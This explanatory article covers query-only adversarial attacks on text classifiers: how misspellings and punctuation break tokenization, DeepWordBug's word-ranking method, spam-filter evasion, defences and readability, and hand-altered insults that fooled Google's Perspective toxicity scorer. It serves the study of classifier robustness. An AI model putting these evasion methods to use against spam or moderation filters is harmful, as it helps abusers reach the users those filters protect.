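# Fooling text classifiers by query alone with misspellings, punctuation and other character edits

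## How text classifiers read text, and what an attacker learns by querying them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and discussion sites use them to flag toxic comments. Others sort reviews into positive and negative (sentiment classification) or news stories by subject (topic classification). In the entailment task, the classifier labels a pair of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first. A modern classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. For each new text, it computes a score for every label, usually a probability, and returns the label with the highest score.

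Very small edits can change the result of this computation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township, which a classifier put under World with 57% confidence. After one letter was changed, turning "mood" into "mooP", the classifier put the item under Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, which means that a classifier gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. If a classifier f gives a text x its correct label y, so that f(x) = y, the attacker wants a text x′ close to x such that f(x′) ≠ y.

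Most people with a motive to fool a text classifier, such as spammers, cannot inspect how it works internally. They can only query it, which means sending it a text and looking at the answer. How well they can fool it this way depends on how it splits up text and how much information each answer contains.

### What a misspelling does to the input

A classifier computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens and looks each one up in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each entry has its own learned vector (a row of numbers), and the model works on those vectors.

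In the older design, each vocabulary entry is a whole word. No vocabulary can hold every string that people might type, so designers add an unknown token to stand for everything else. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that almost any misspelling turns an important word into the unknown token, whose vector is probably very different from the original word's. The attacker doesn't need to choose the misspelling carefully, because every unlisted spelling becomes the same token.

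Most current language models use subword tokenizers, which keep common words whole and build rarer ones from pieces. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes briefly. It starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. WordPiece, which the BERT family of models uses, chooses its merges by a slightly different rule. A third design uses single characters or bytes instead of learned pieces.

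*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows the tokens that real tokenizers produce for "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The first row of the table below adds the word-vocabulary case for comparison. The mark ## means that a piece continues a word.

| Tokenizer | Unit | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vocabulary without "doctro" | words | doctor | unknown token |
| mBERT | subwords (WordPiece) | doctor | doc, ##tro |
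| GPT-4o | subwords (byte-pair) | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama-3.2 | subwords (byte-pair) | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| ByT5 | bytes | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

Under a subword tokenizer, the model receives two or three fragments of a misspelled word in place of one familiar token, and it may have seen some of them very rarely in training. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and the rare token "sembly". The choice of misspelling affects how much of the word stays recognisable. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), BERT's tokenizer splits "robustnesss" into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which keeps the stem intact. It splits "natuee", a typo for "nature" in *Noisy Text Data* (2020), into "nat", "##ue" and "##e", which leaves nothing recognisable. A stray f in "development" yields "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", according to *From Tokens to Words*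 (2024). An attacker therefore has good reason to try several misspellings of the same word.

BERT's tokenizer splits text at every space and punctuation mark before WordPiece runs, so an apostrophe inserted into the middle of a word splits the word regardless of what the vocabulary contains.

Evidence is mixed on whether byte-level models cope better with typos, even though a typo like "doctro" differs from "doctor" in only two of six bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that were identical except for the tokenizer, then gave them multiple-choice questions containing the kinds of errors people make. On English spelling and grammar errors, the version with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 4% of its accuracy, against an average of 11%. On English typos such as "doctro", it lost 17%, slightly worse than the average of 15%, while the mBERT version lost only 11%. The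 general part of the benchmark has only 40 base questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The benchmark also measures accidental errors, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging error available in a particular text.

*Adv-BERT* shows that the effect of a typo depends on which word it changes. BERT correctly classified 92.9% of sentences from a standard sentiment dataset. With one typo in a randomly chosen word, accuracy fell to 86.1%. It fell to 69.0% when the typo was in the most informative word, but only to 91.7% when it was in the least informative. The experimenters identified the informative words by looking inside the model. An attacker without that access has to find them by querying it.

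### What comes back from a query

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the output. An attacker with score access sees only the probability of each label, and one with label-only access sees only the predicted label.

Suppose a sentiment classifier returns "positive, 0.96" for "a wonderful film". The attacker deletes "wonderful" and the score falls to 0.55. Restoring that word and deleting "film" instead gives 0.95. The classifier's score depends much more on "wonderful", so the attacker puts the typo there. Testing every word of an n-word text this way takes n + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. With label-only access, all three answers in this example would have been "positive", and the attacker would have learned almost nothing. The attacker then gets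 information only when an edit changes the label, so label-only attacks tend to start from a text that already has a different label and work back towards the original.

Papers call much of this "black-box" but disagree on what the word covers. Gao and colleagues define it as being able to query the classifier without knowing its internals, but their method also needs the classifier's scores, because it subtracts one from another. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) also counts attacks that make no queries and use only the test data. A success rate "in the black-box setting" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see.

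### Spam filters, 2004 and 2005

People were attacking text classifiers long before deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) noted that spammers were already adding innocent words to their mail and breaking up suspicious ones with "spurious punctuation". It modelled the contest as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter, which in effect gives each word a weight for or against spam and adds up the weights. The spammer knew everything about the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the original filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter designed with exact knowledge of the spammer's strategy missed 93.

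Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the all-knowing attacker unrealistic and assumed one with label-only access instead. This spammer opens a test account behind the filter, sends messages to it and observes which ones arrive. The search starts from a legitimate message that gets through. It undoes the differences between that message and the intended spam one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. It then tries to replace pairs of remaining differences with a single one, and stops when no step helps. Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up word weights, the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. In their experiments, more than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum. The search took many queries, with a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list.

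Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measures how well an attacker can use queries to find words that make any spam look legitimate. The attacker first turns a legitimate message into spam one word at a time, stopping when the label flips, so that the message is only just spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to that message, one per query. Any word that flips the label back is a "good" word. A slower version also ranks the good words by strength. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters, and the number of queries used to find them.

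| Attack | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public word counts | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two but also the easier to defeat by query, because it placed large weights on a few words. The spammer has to make the sixty thousand queries only once and can then use the list on millions of messages. An attacker who searches for the right typo in one text has to query the classifier again for the next text.

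Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) observed that a mail provider can easily defeat such attacks by withholding feedback, such as delivery errors, from spammers. This does not help against a spammer who has an account behind the filter, or against the attack that needs no queries. The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often.

### Why image attacks do not carry over

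Adversarial examples in the modern sense come from image recognition, where white-box attacks are simple. An image is a grid of numbers, and any of them can go up or down by a little. Zhang and colleagues describe the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method. If J(x, y) is the model's loss (its error on image x with correct label y), the attacker adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

to the image. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The result is still an image, and to a person it looks the same.

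Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A character-level model typically represents the letter d as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the fourth place. Adding 0.1 to some entries and subtracting it from others produces a row that no longer stands for any letter. The attacker could instead slightly change a word's learned vector, but the new vector will almost certainly not match any word, and the nearest real word may be unrelated to the original. Even a valid edit is visible to the reader, and some edits change the correct label, as when deleting "not" from a review reverses its sentiment.

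HotFlip gets around the first difficulty by using the gradient to rank edits. At each position in the text, the gradient entry for character b minus the entry for character a estimates how much the loss would rise if a became b. The attacker makes the swap with the largest estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping several promising versions of the text at each step. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible swap. An attacker without gradients who wanted the exact figures would have to query each swap separately, which takes 13,800 queries per edit for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

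Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a character-level classifier that sorted news into four topics. When allowed to change 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 0.9 confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones. The experiment also shows that reading text character by character does not by itself protect a classifier. When the attack turned "local" into "loral", the words closest to it in the model's internal representation were "moral" and "coral".

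A query-only attacker run for comparison did much worse, but it proposed random character changes without first working out which words mattered. DeepWordBug, the 2018 attack by Gao and colleagues, added a step that identified those words first.

### Measuring the edit and the damage

The usual measure of how much an attacker has altered a text is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The distance from "viagra" to "vi@gra" is 1 (one replacement), as is the distance from "without" to "withou't" (one insertion). The distance from "doctor" to "doctro" is 2, because swapping two neighbouring characters takes two replacements, or a deletion and an insertion. Some variants count a swap as a single edit, so two papers can give different distances for the same typo.

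Edit distance does not measure meaning. For example, "now" is one edit away from "not". Many attacks therefore add a similarity score. A sentence-encoding model turns the original and edited texts into vectors, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The attack discards any candidate whose score falls below a chosen threshold. Researchers disagree about whether a high score guarantees that human readers would find the same meaning in both texts.

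Consider a classifier that labels 838 of 1,000 test texts correctly. An attack makes it mislabel 664 of those, leaving 174 correct. After-attack accuracy is 174 out of 1,000, or 17.4%. The attack success rate is 664 out of 838, or 79.2%, because the rate excludes texts the classifier already had wrong.

The fall from 83.8% to 17.4% is a drop of 66.4 percentage points, or a relative drop of 79.2% (66.4 / 83.8). The relative drop equals the success rate as long as the attack leaves already misclassified texts alone. A paper that says an attack "reduced accuracy by" some percentage could mean either figure. If a weaker classifier gets 600 of the 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 475 of those, the success rate is still 79.2%, but accuracy drops by only 47.5 points. The drop in points therefore depends partly on how accurate the classifier was before the attack.

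An after-attack accuracy of 17.4% on a two-label task is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the attacker works on each text separately and stops as soon as the classifier mislabels it.

### Comparing attacks, and training against them

Early papers tested their attacks on different texts and models, which made the numbers hard to compare. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a software toolkit that rebuilds 16 published attacks from four interchangeable parts. A goal function defines success, for example any wrong label. A transformation produces candidate edits, say by swapping or deleting letters. Constraints rule out unacceptable candidates, by edit distance or similarity score. A search method selects which candidates to try and in what order. The most common search in the collection ranks the words by importance and edits the most important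 first. Classifiers in the toolkit return their scores, so by default the attacker sees more than the label.

The toolkit also supports the most common defence, adversarial training, which means further training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. HotFlip's speed had already made this practical for character edits. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on HotFlip's own examples, the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, which is still very high. Training on random character changes lowered it only to 95.63%, so the quality of the examples mattered. Training on HotFlip's examples also slightly reduced errors on clean text, from 8.27% to 7.65%.

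Morris and colleagues ran a similar test on a small sentiment classifier, using DeepWordBug as the attack. Before adversarial training, the classifier's accuracy was 77.30% on clean texts and 23.46% under attack. After 75 rounds of training, accuracy under attack had risen to 44.74%, and clean accuracy had fallen to 73.16%. The attack's success rate fell from about 70% to about 39%. The same training also raised accuracy from 2.23% to 13.42% against an attack that substitutes whole words. It made no useful difference against another misspelling attack, published by Pruthi and colleagues in 2019, where accuracy was 59.01% before training and 58.28% after.

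## DeepWordBug, 2018: misspelling the words that matter most

In DeepWordBug, the attacker first queries the classifier to find which words it relies on, then misspells those words. Gao and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested the attack on film reviews and emails in a 2018 workshop paper, and on eight datasets in an extended version. Their main target was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of model that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word.

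### Ranking the words

Let x₁ x₂ … xₙ be the words of the text and F the classifier's score for the correct label. The most direct ranking replaces one word at a time with the unknown token u and records how far the score falls:

replace-one(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … u … xₙ)

The workshop paper used a close relative of this score, which deletes the word instead of replacing it. Gao and colleagues also devised scores suited to a model that reads in order. The head score measures how much a word adds to everything before it, and the tail score how much it adds to everything after it:

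head(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

tail(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

combined(xᵢ) = head(xᵢ) + λ · tail(xᵢ)

The constant λ sets the weight of the tail score. (The workshop paper's pseudocode has the tail subtraction the wrong way round, which would set the two halves of the combined score against each other. The definition in its text is presumably the intended one.)

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "wonderful cast and superb script" a positive score of 0.98 and an empty text 0.50. The scores in this table are invented, and λ is set to 1.

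| Word | F, start of text to this word | F, this word to end of text | Head | Tail | Combined | Replace-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| cast | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| and | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| superb | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| script | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

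Replacing only "wonderful" barely lowers the classifier's score because "superb" is still there, and replacing only "superb" barely lowers it either. Replace-one scoring therefore gives both words small scores, which in a long review full of praise could easily get lost among those of irrelevant words. The head score is high for "wonderful", which comes before any other praise, the tail score is high for "superb", and the combined score is high for both.

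Gao and colleagues note that an LSTM can produce every head score in a single pass, since it can compute a prediction after each word. Someone running the model can do this, but an attacker who can only query it has to submit each beginning of the text separately, as the attack toolkit OpenAttack does. For a 200-word email, the combined score takes about 400 queries, roughly twice as many as the replace-one score. The original algorithm makes no further queries after scoring, so it doesn't check whether the attack worked.

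### Turning a word into the unknown token

The attacker takes the top m words in the ranking and misspells each in one of four ways. In the paper's example, "Computer" becomes "Comptuer" by swapping two neighbouring letters, "Computnr" by substituting a random letter, "Compter" by deleting a letter, or "Comnputer" by inserting one.

On a model with a word vocabulary, all four edits usually turn the word into the unknown token. If the attacker sends "wondreful cast and supreb script", the classifier receives the unknown token, "cast", "and", the unknown token and "script". It no longer receives either word of praise, though a person can still read both. A bigger vocabulary doesn't help much, because it still won't contain "supreb". When Gao and colleagues attacked LSTMs with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words, the size made no real difference.

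They also argue that a misspelling will hardly ever turn into another word in the dictionary, since there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary seldom has more than 30,000 words. This argument is sound for long words, but it treats a misspelling as a random string, and one-letter changes to short words produce real words much more often ("film" becomes "firm" or "file"). Such a change can fail to produce an unknown token and can also alter the meaning.

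The second model in the extended tests was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors along a sequence of characters. It has no unknown word token, so the attack had to damage the patterns, which it did by replacing characters with spaces. Changing "could" to "co ld" and "reform" to "ref rm" switched the model's label for a news item about a Saudi trial from World (score 0.82) to Sci/Tech (0.81).

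### How far accuracy fell

The workshop tests used two small LSTMs, one processing text from left to right and the other in both directions. The two datasets were film reviews from IMDB and a mix of spam and legitimate emails from the Enron collection. The attacker misspelled 20 words in each text. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| How the attacker chose the words | IMDB, one direction | IMDB, both directions | Enron, one direction | Enron, both directions |
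|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3 | 86.7 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| At random | 84.0 | 84.4 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| By deleting each word in turn | 55.3 | 55.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Head score | 72.7 | 48.1 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| Tail score | 56.1 | 33.2 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Combined score | 41.6 | 25.8 | 44.8 | 40.0 |

The IMDB columns are the best evidence for the ranking. An average review has about 216 words, and the attacker changed roughly 9% of them. Misspelling a random 9% lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about two percentage points, while misspelling the 9% with the highest combined scores lowered it by 45 and 61 points.

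On Enron, by contrast, misspelling random words lowered accuracy by about 24 points, and choosing words by deletion ranking lowered it less. Gao and colleagues wrote that random choice has "hardly any influence", but this holds only for the film reviews. Something about unknown words in themselves was causing the spam filter to make errors.

The extended tests covered Enron and seven other datasets: AG's News (news items in four topics), two sets of Amazon reviews, two of Yelp reviews, questions from Yahoo Answers and encyclopedia entries from DBPedia. The attacker could make up to 30 edits per text. Against the word-level LSTM, each edit was a random letter substitution, with one per word. Choosing words by tail scoring reduced the LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% in relative terms, compared with 7% for choosing them at random and 16% for choosing them by gradient size, which requires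 white-box access. Against the character-level CNN, the best scoring method reduced accuracy by an average of 48%.

An attacker who can see inside the model and uses its gradients does worse than one who can only query it. A gradient describes what happens when a word's vector moves by a tiny amount, while a misspelling replaces the whole vector with a distant one. Querying the classifier with the word removed comes much closer to measuring the effect of the actual edit.

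One of the gradient results is also wrong as printed. On AG's News, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 48.5%, which the paper gives as a drop of 10.13%, but the relative drop between those figures is 46.4%. If the 10.13% is right, accuracy after the attack should have been about 81%. Correcting the drop to 46.4% would raise the gradient's average drop across the eight datasets from 16% to about 20%, assuming Gao and colleagues averaged the printed figures. The average drop from tail scoring would still be far larger.

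Later evidence suggests that ranking isn't always so valuable. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of ordering the words in attacks that replace words with related ones and may continue until the label changes. In tests against BERT with nine combinations of dataset and replacement rule, ranking by the unknown-token method always beat a random order, but the gain in success rate was under four points in seven of the nine, and only 0.2 points in one. The largest gain, 20 points, came on long Yelp reviews. Random order used fewer queries in all nine because it needs none for ranking. An attacker who may edit every word will eventually reach the important ones, so ranking matters most when the number of edits is tightly limited.

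### Thirty edits in a forty-word text

A budget of 30 misspelled words covers about 20% of an average Enron email, which has 149 words, but about three quarters of an average AG's News item. The 68% average therefore combines quite different attacks. According to the documentation for the *DeepWordBug* code (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), the attack misspells every word when a text is shorter than the budget, so the ranking has no effect on those texts.

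This makes the random result on AG's News hard to believe. Accuracy supposedly fell only from 90.5% to 89.3% with three quarters of the words misspelled. In a related test on a four-topic task, thirty well-chosen substitutions brought accuracy down to about 12%. The results should be much closer, because two attackers who each alter 30 words of a 40-word item must have at least 20 of those words in common, and in items of 30 words or fewer they would alter exactly the same words. The random attacker probably altered far fewer than thirty words, perhaps because some of the random positions fell on the padding that fills short texts up to a fixed length. If so, the average drop of 7% for random choice is too low, and the ranking looks better than it should. The IMDB comparison doesn't have this problem, because 20 words are a small part of a review.

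The algorithm also makes every edit it is allowed, because it never checks whether the classifier already gets the text wrong. The number of edits in these experiments is therefore an upper limit, and the number needed could be much lower. In one example from the paper, misspelling "news" and "thousands" lowered an email's spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

Making more edits than needed also affects the paper's finding on whether rejecting uncertain predictions could protect a classifier. On Enron, 90% of the successful adversarial examples received the wrong label with a probability above 0.9, so a confidence threshold would catch few of them. But those texts had up to 30 edits each. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed would often leave the score close to the boundary, where a threshold might work better.

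### Why unknown words looked like spam

Gao and colleagues found that about 70% of the unknown tokens in the Enron data occur in spam. Spammers misspell and break up words, so a filter trained on their mail may learn to associate unknown words with spam. Each misspelling would then both hide a word and add a little evidence for spam, which probably explains why random edits did so much damage on Enron.

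Another of the paper's examples is a legitimate email asking whether anyone objects to mapping the east Texas gas system to one price curve or another. The attack misspells 14 of its 23 words, producing strings such as "woulg yuo hvae". Three more words were already missing from the filter's vocabulary, so it receives 17 unknown words and six it recognizes. The email's spam score rises from 0.00 to 1.00.

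The skew works against a spammer because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their attack is better at making legitimate mail look like spam than at getting spam through. The overall accuracy of 40% on Enron doesn't show this difference. In a test on the LSTM, they also measured accuracy separately by label. It fell to 20% for negative texts but stayed at 60% for positive ones, and they suggest the skew as a possible cause. The skew varies by dataset and is very small in AG's News.

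### Using the same misspellings on another model

An attacker who can't query the target often enough could attack a substitute model and send the altered texts to the target. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with four LSTMs, using 20 misspellings per text. Two of the models learned their word vectors from scratch, and the other two started from pretrained vectors. Whichever model the examples came from, the other three models' accuracy fell to between 31% and 61%. The extended version of the paper reports that accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

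Transferred examples fooled one model more often than a direct attack did. The left-to-right LSTM with vectors learned from scratch kept 41.6% accuracy on examples made against itself, but only 38.2% to 40.7% on examples made against the other three models. This makes sense if all four models depend on the same words of praise and complaint. A misspelling chosen for one model removes the word for all of them, provided that they all use a word vocabulary with an unknown token.

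### Spelling correction and adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. Gao and colleagues tested this by passing texts that the attack had already altered through a small Python autocorrector, then through an LSTM that sorts text into four topics and scored 88.45% on clean text. The number after each type of misspelling is how many times it was applied to a word.

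| Misspelling | Accuracy without corrector | Accuracy with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 1 | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Swap, 1 | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| Substitution, 1 | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| Deletion, 1 | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Substitution, 2 | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Deletion, 2 | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Without the corrector, the type of misspelling hardly matters, as one would expect if they all produce the same unknown token. The type matters a great deal once the corrector is added, because it undid most of the damage from a single inserted letter but little of the damage from two deleted ones. People also find missing letters harder to restore, so an attacker who deletes letters to get past the corrector makes the text somewhat harder to read.

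These figures probably overstate how well the corrector works, because the attacker chose the misspellings without knowing about it. Someone querying the whole system could try several misspellings of each word and keep one that the corrector leaves unchanged or turns into the wrong word.

Gao and colleagues raise two other objections to autocorrection. Their corrector was slow because it could not process texts in batches, and spammers could hide malicious content in misspellings that the corrector would then fix, making the message look normal. The second objection has some force where the misspelling was itself evidence of spam, as in the Enron data. Otherwise it seems strange, because a corrector that restores "viagra" gives the filter the word it needs to detect the spam.

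For adversarial training, the researchers generated 20,000 adversarial examples from training texts and trained the model on these and their originals for ten rounds. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose from about 12% to 62%, with a slight loss on clean text. A word-level model receives the same unknown token for every misspelling, so it can't learn from this training what "supreb" means. It can only learn to rely more on the remaining words and less on the unknown token. An attacker who ranked the words again using the retrained model would presumably target those remaining words.

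### Can people still read it?

A misspelled text keeps its correct label only if people can still read it. Gao and colleagues did not test this with readers. They called readability subjective, said they believed most readers would understand the examples, and cited psychological research in which swapped letters slowed reading by only about 11%.

That research is *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006), which Rayner, White and colleagues wrote in response to an internet hoax. The hoax claimed that researchers at Cambridge had found that the order of letters in a word is unimportant. Thirty students read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in every content word longer than four letters, which was about 40% of the words.

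| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Start of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The 11% figure is thus the effect of the mildest kind of swap. The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, though half said they had not understood a few words. A later sentence-reading experiment, in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, also found that swaps at the start of a word disrupt reading most.

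Not all of DeepWordBug's misspellings are mild. Its examples include "hte" for "the" and "gsa" for "gas", and it misspells words of two or three letters, which Rayner and colleagues left alone. In a short news item, it also alters a much larger share of the words than the 40% that Rayner and colleagues altered in their sentences. They warned that the slowdown would probably be greater if every word were affected.

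The main LSTM results come from substituted letters, not swapped ones, so the 11% figure is no guide to how much they hinder readers. Rayner and colleagues report older experiments on substitution in the same two-page article. Replacing inner letters with dissimilar ones ("prkylem" for "problem") tripled reading time, and doing so at the start of the word ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. Comprehension also suffered. Those examples change two letters per word where DeepWordBug usually changes one, so its substitutions probably hinder readers less.

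Scrambled words can be very hard to read even when their first and last letters stay in place, contrary to the popular idea that only those letters matter. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, gives the example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery".

Gao and colleagues are very likely right that a reader would still recognise the sentiment of a long review with twenty misspellings. A reader could probably also identify the topic of a badly garbled news item, though more slowly. The gas-curve email is a harder case. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that too many misspellings may irreversibly change a text's meaning. Even when the meaning survives, readers would notice that such a text is not ordinary writing.

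### A genetic search that alters fewer words

An attacker can try to make the changes to a text less noticeable by searching more extensively for good edits. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* with a genetic algorithm, which breeds better candidates from existing ones. They compared their attack with DeepWordBug.

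Their search begins with 64 versions of the text, in which near-synonyms replace some of the important words. In the stronger variant, half of these versions also contain typos in fewer than 10% of their words, made by swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. The algorithm rates each version on how much it shifts the classifier's score, how many words it leaves unchanged, and how similar it is to the original, as measured by a sentence-encoding model. It joins the beginning of one well-rated version to the end of another, makes further random changes, and keeps the best results. After at most 60 rounds, it selects a final text, giving extra weight to fluency as measured by a language model.

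Mathai and colleagues attacked three LSTM classifiers, which read words, characters or both, on two sentiment datasets, SST (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (full reviews). The table shows averages over the three classifiers.

| | Genetic search | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, SST | 65.7% | 43.9% |
| Words altered per text, SST | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Success rate, IMDB | 36.5% | 18.1% |
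| Words altered per text, IMDB | 12.6 | 19.7 |

The genetic search succeeded more often with fewer changes, but it could substitute words as well as misspell them. It also had to query the classifier about a whole population of texts in every round. DeepWordBug's examples transferred better in nine of twelve model pairings. Mathai and colleagues attribute this to the unknown token, which each typo produces regardless of the classifier. The three exceptions all involved transfer to the character-level model, which has no such token for words.

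The comparison also casts doubt on how well the original results generalise. With 20 misspellings per review, Gao and colleagues cut a word-level LSTM's accuracy on IMDB by 52% in relative terms. With almost the same number, Mathai and colleagues achieved a success rate of 24.9% against their own model. The task and the general type of model were the same, so the details of the classifier, or of how each team ran the attack, must matter a lot.

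The paper's printed accuracies under attack are 100% minus the success rate, so they leave out texts the model had already misclassified. For example, the character-level model on SST is listed at 26.33%, but it classified only 75.26% of texts correctly before the attack. Its after-attack accuracy on all test texts would be about 20%.

Mathai and colleagues also showed pairs of original and altered texts to 34 students and researchers. The participants gave both texts the same label 94% of the time and judged the meaning to be the same in 85% of cases. The abstract says that users could not tell the texts apart 94% of the time, but giving them the same label is a different and easier test to pass. All of the altered texts came from the genetic search, so the study did not test whether people can read DeepWordBug's.

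### Later versions and later targets

Researchers who report results for "DeepWordBug" today have usually run somebody's reimplementation, and these differ from the original in ways that affect the numbers.

| | Original | TextAttack | OpenAttack, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Head, tail, combined or replace-one | Replace-one | Replace-one |
| Misspelling | One chosen type | Tries all four types and keeps the most damaging | Look-alike characters |
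| Limit | Up to 30 words | Edit distance of 30, skipping very common words such as "the" | 5 words |
| Stops at first error | No | Yes | No |

TextAttack's version is the more sensible attack because it avoids unnecessary edits and tests up to four misspellings of each word it edits, rather than accepting a random one. The testing takes more queries, but it helps against a subword tokenizer, where some misspellings do more damage than others. In OpenAttack's version, if the user selects the non-default head or tail scoring, the code sorts the words in the wrong direction and misspells the least influential ones first.

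Classifiers built on subword tokenizers have replaced the small word-level LSTM that Gao and colleagues attacked. The LSTM read misspelled words as a single unknown token, so any misspelling worked as well as any other. Subword tokenizers don't do this, and the 68% average drop applies to the older design. Other researchers have continued to use the procedure, running it against BERT and Llama 2 and adapting it to insert punctuation. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used it to attack language models that review scientific papers.

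*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which was used to judge long answers to questions. DeepWordBug changed the model's prediction on 25% of the test items, compared with 15.6% for TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms. Misspelled texts also lowered the performance of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that has since been superseded, by about 10%.

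## Attacks on commercial services: Google's toxicity scorer and TextBugger

Gao and colleagues attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. Someone attacking a commercial service doesn't know its vocabulary or training data and may have to pay for each query, and the company can replace the model at any time. Two groups tried character edits under these conditions. In 2017, one group altered insults by hand and typed them into Google's toxicity scorer. A year later, the other automated the search for edits and ran it against services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several smaller companies.

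### Nine phrases on a demonstration page

Perspective is a service that other programs can query over the internet to get a comment's toxicity score, between 0 and 1. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017, after panels of ten people had rated millions of comments to provide training data. The New York Times planned to use the scores to flag comments for its human moderators. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

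At the launch, anyone could type a phrase into a demonstration page and see its score as a percentage. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine of the page's example phrases and altered the insulting words by putting a dot between two letters, doubling a letter, swapping two letters or spacing out all the letters. These are five of the nine results, from 24 February 2017.

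| Phrase | Alteration | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| … you're an idiot | idiiot | 84% | 20% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer … | st.upid | 86% | 2% |
| It's stupid and wrong | stuipd | 89% | 17% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | mo.ron | 80% | 13% |
| Screw you trump supporters | S c r e w | 79% | 17% |

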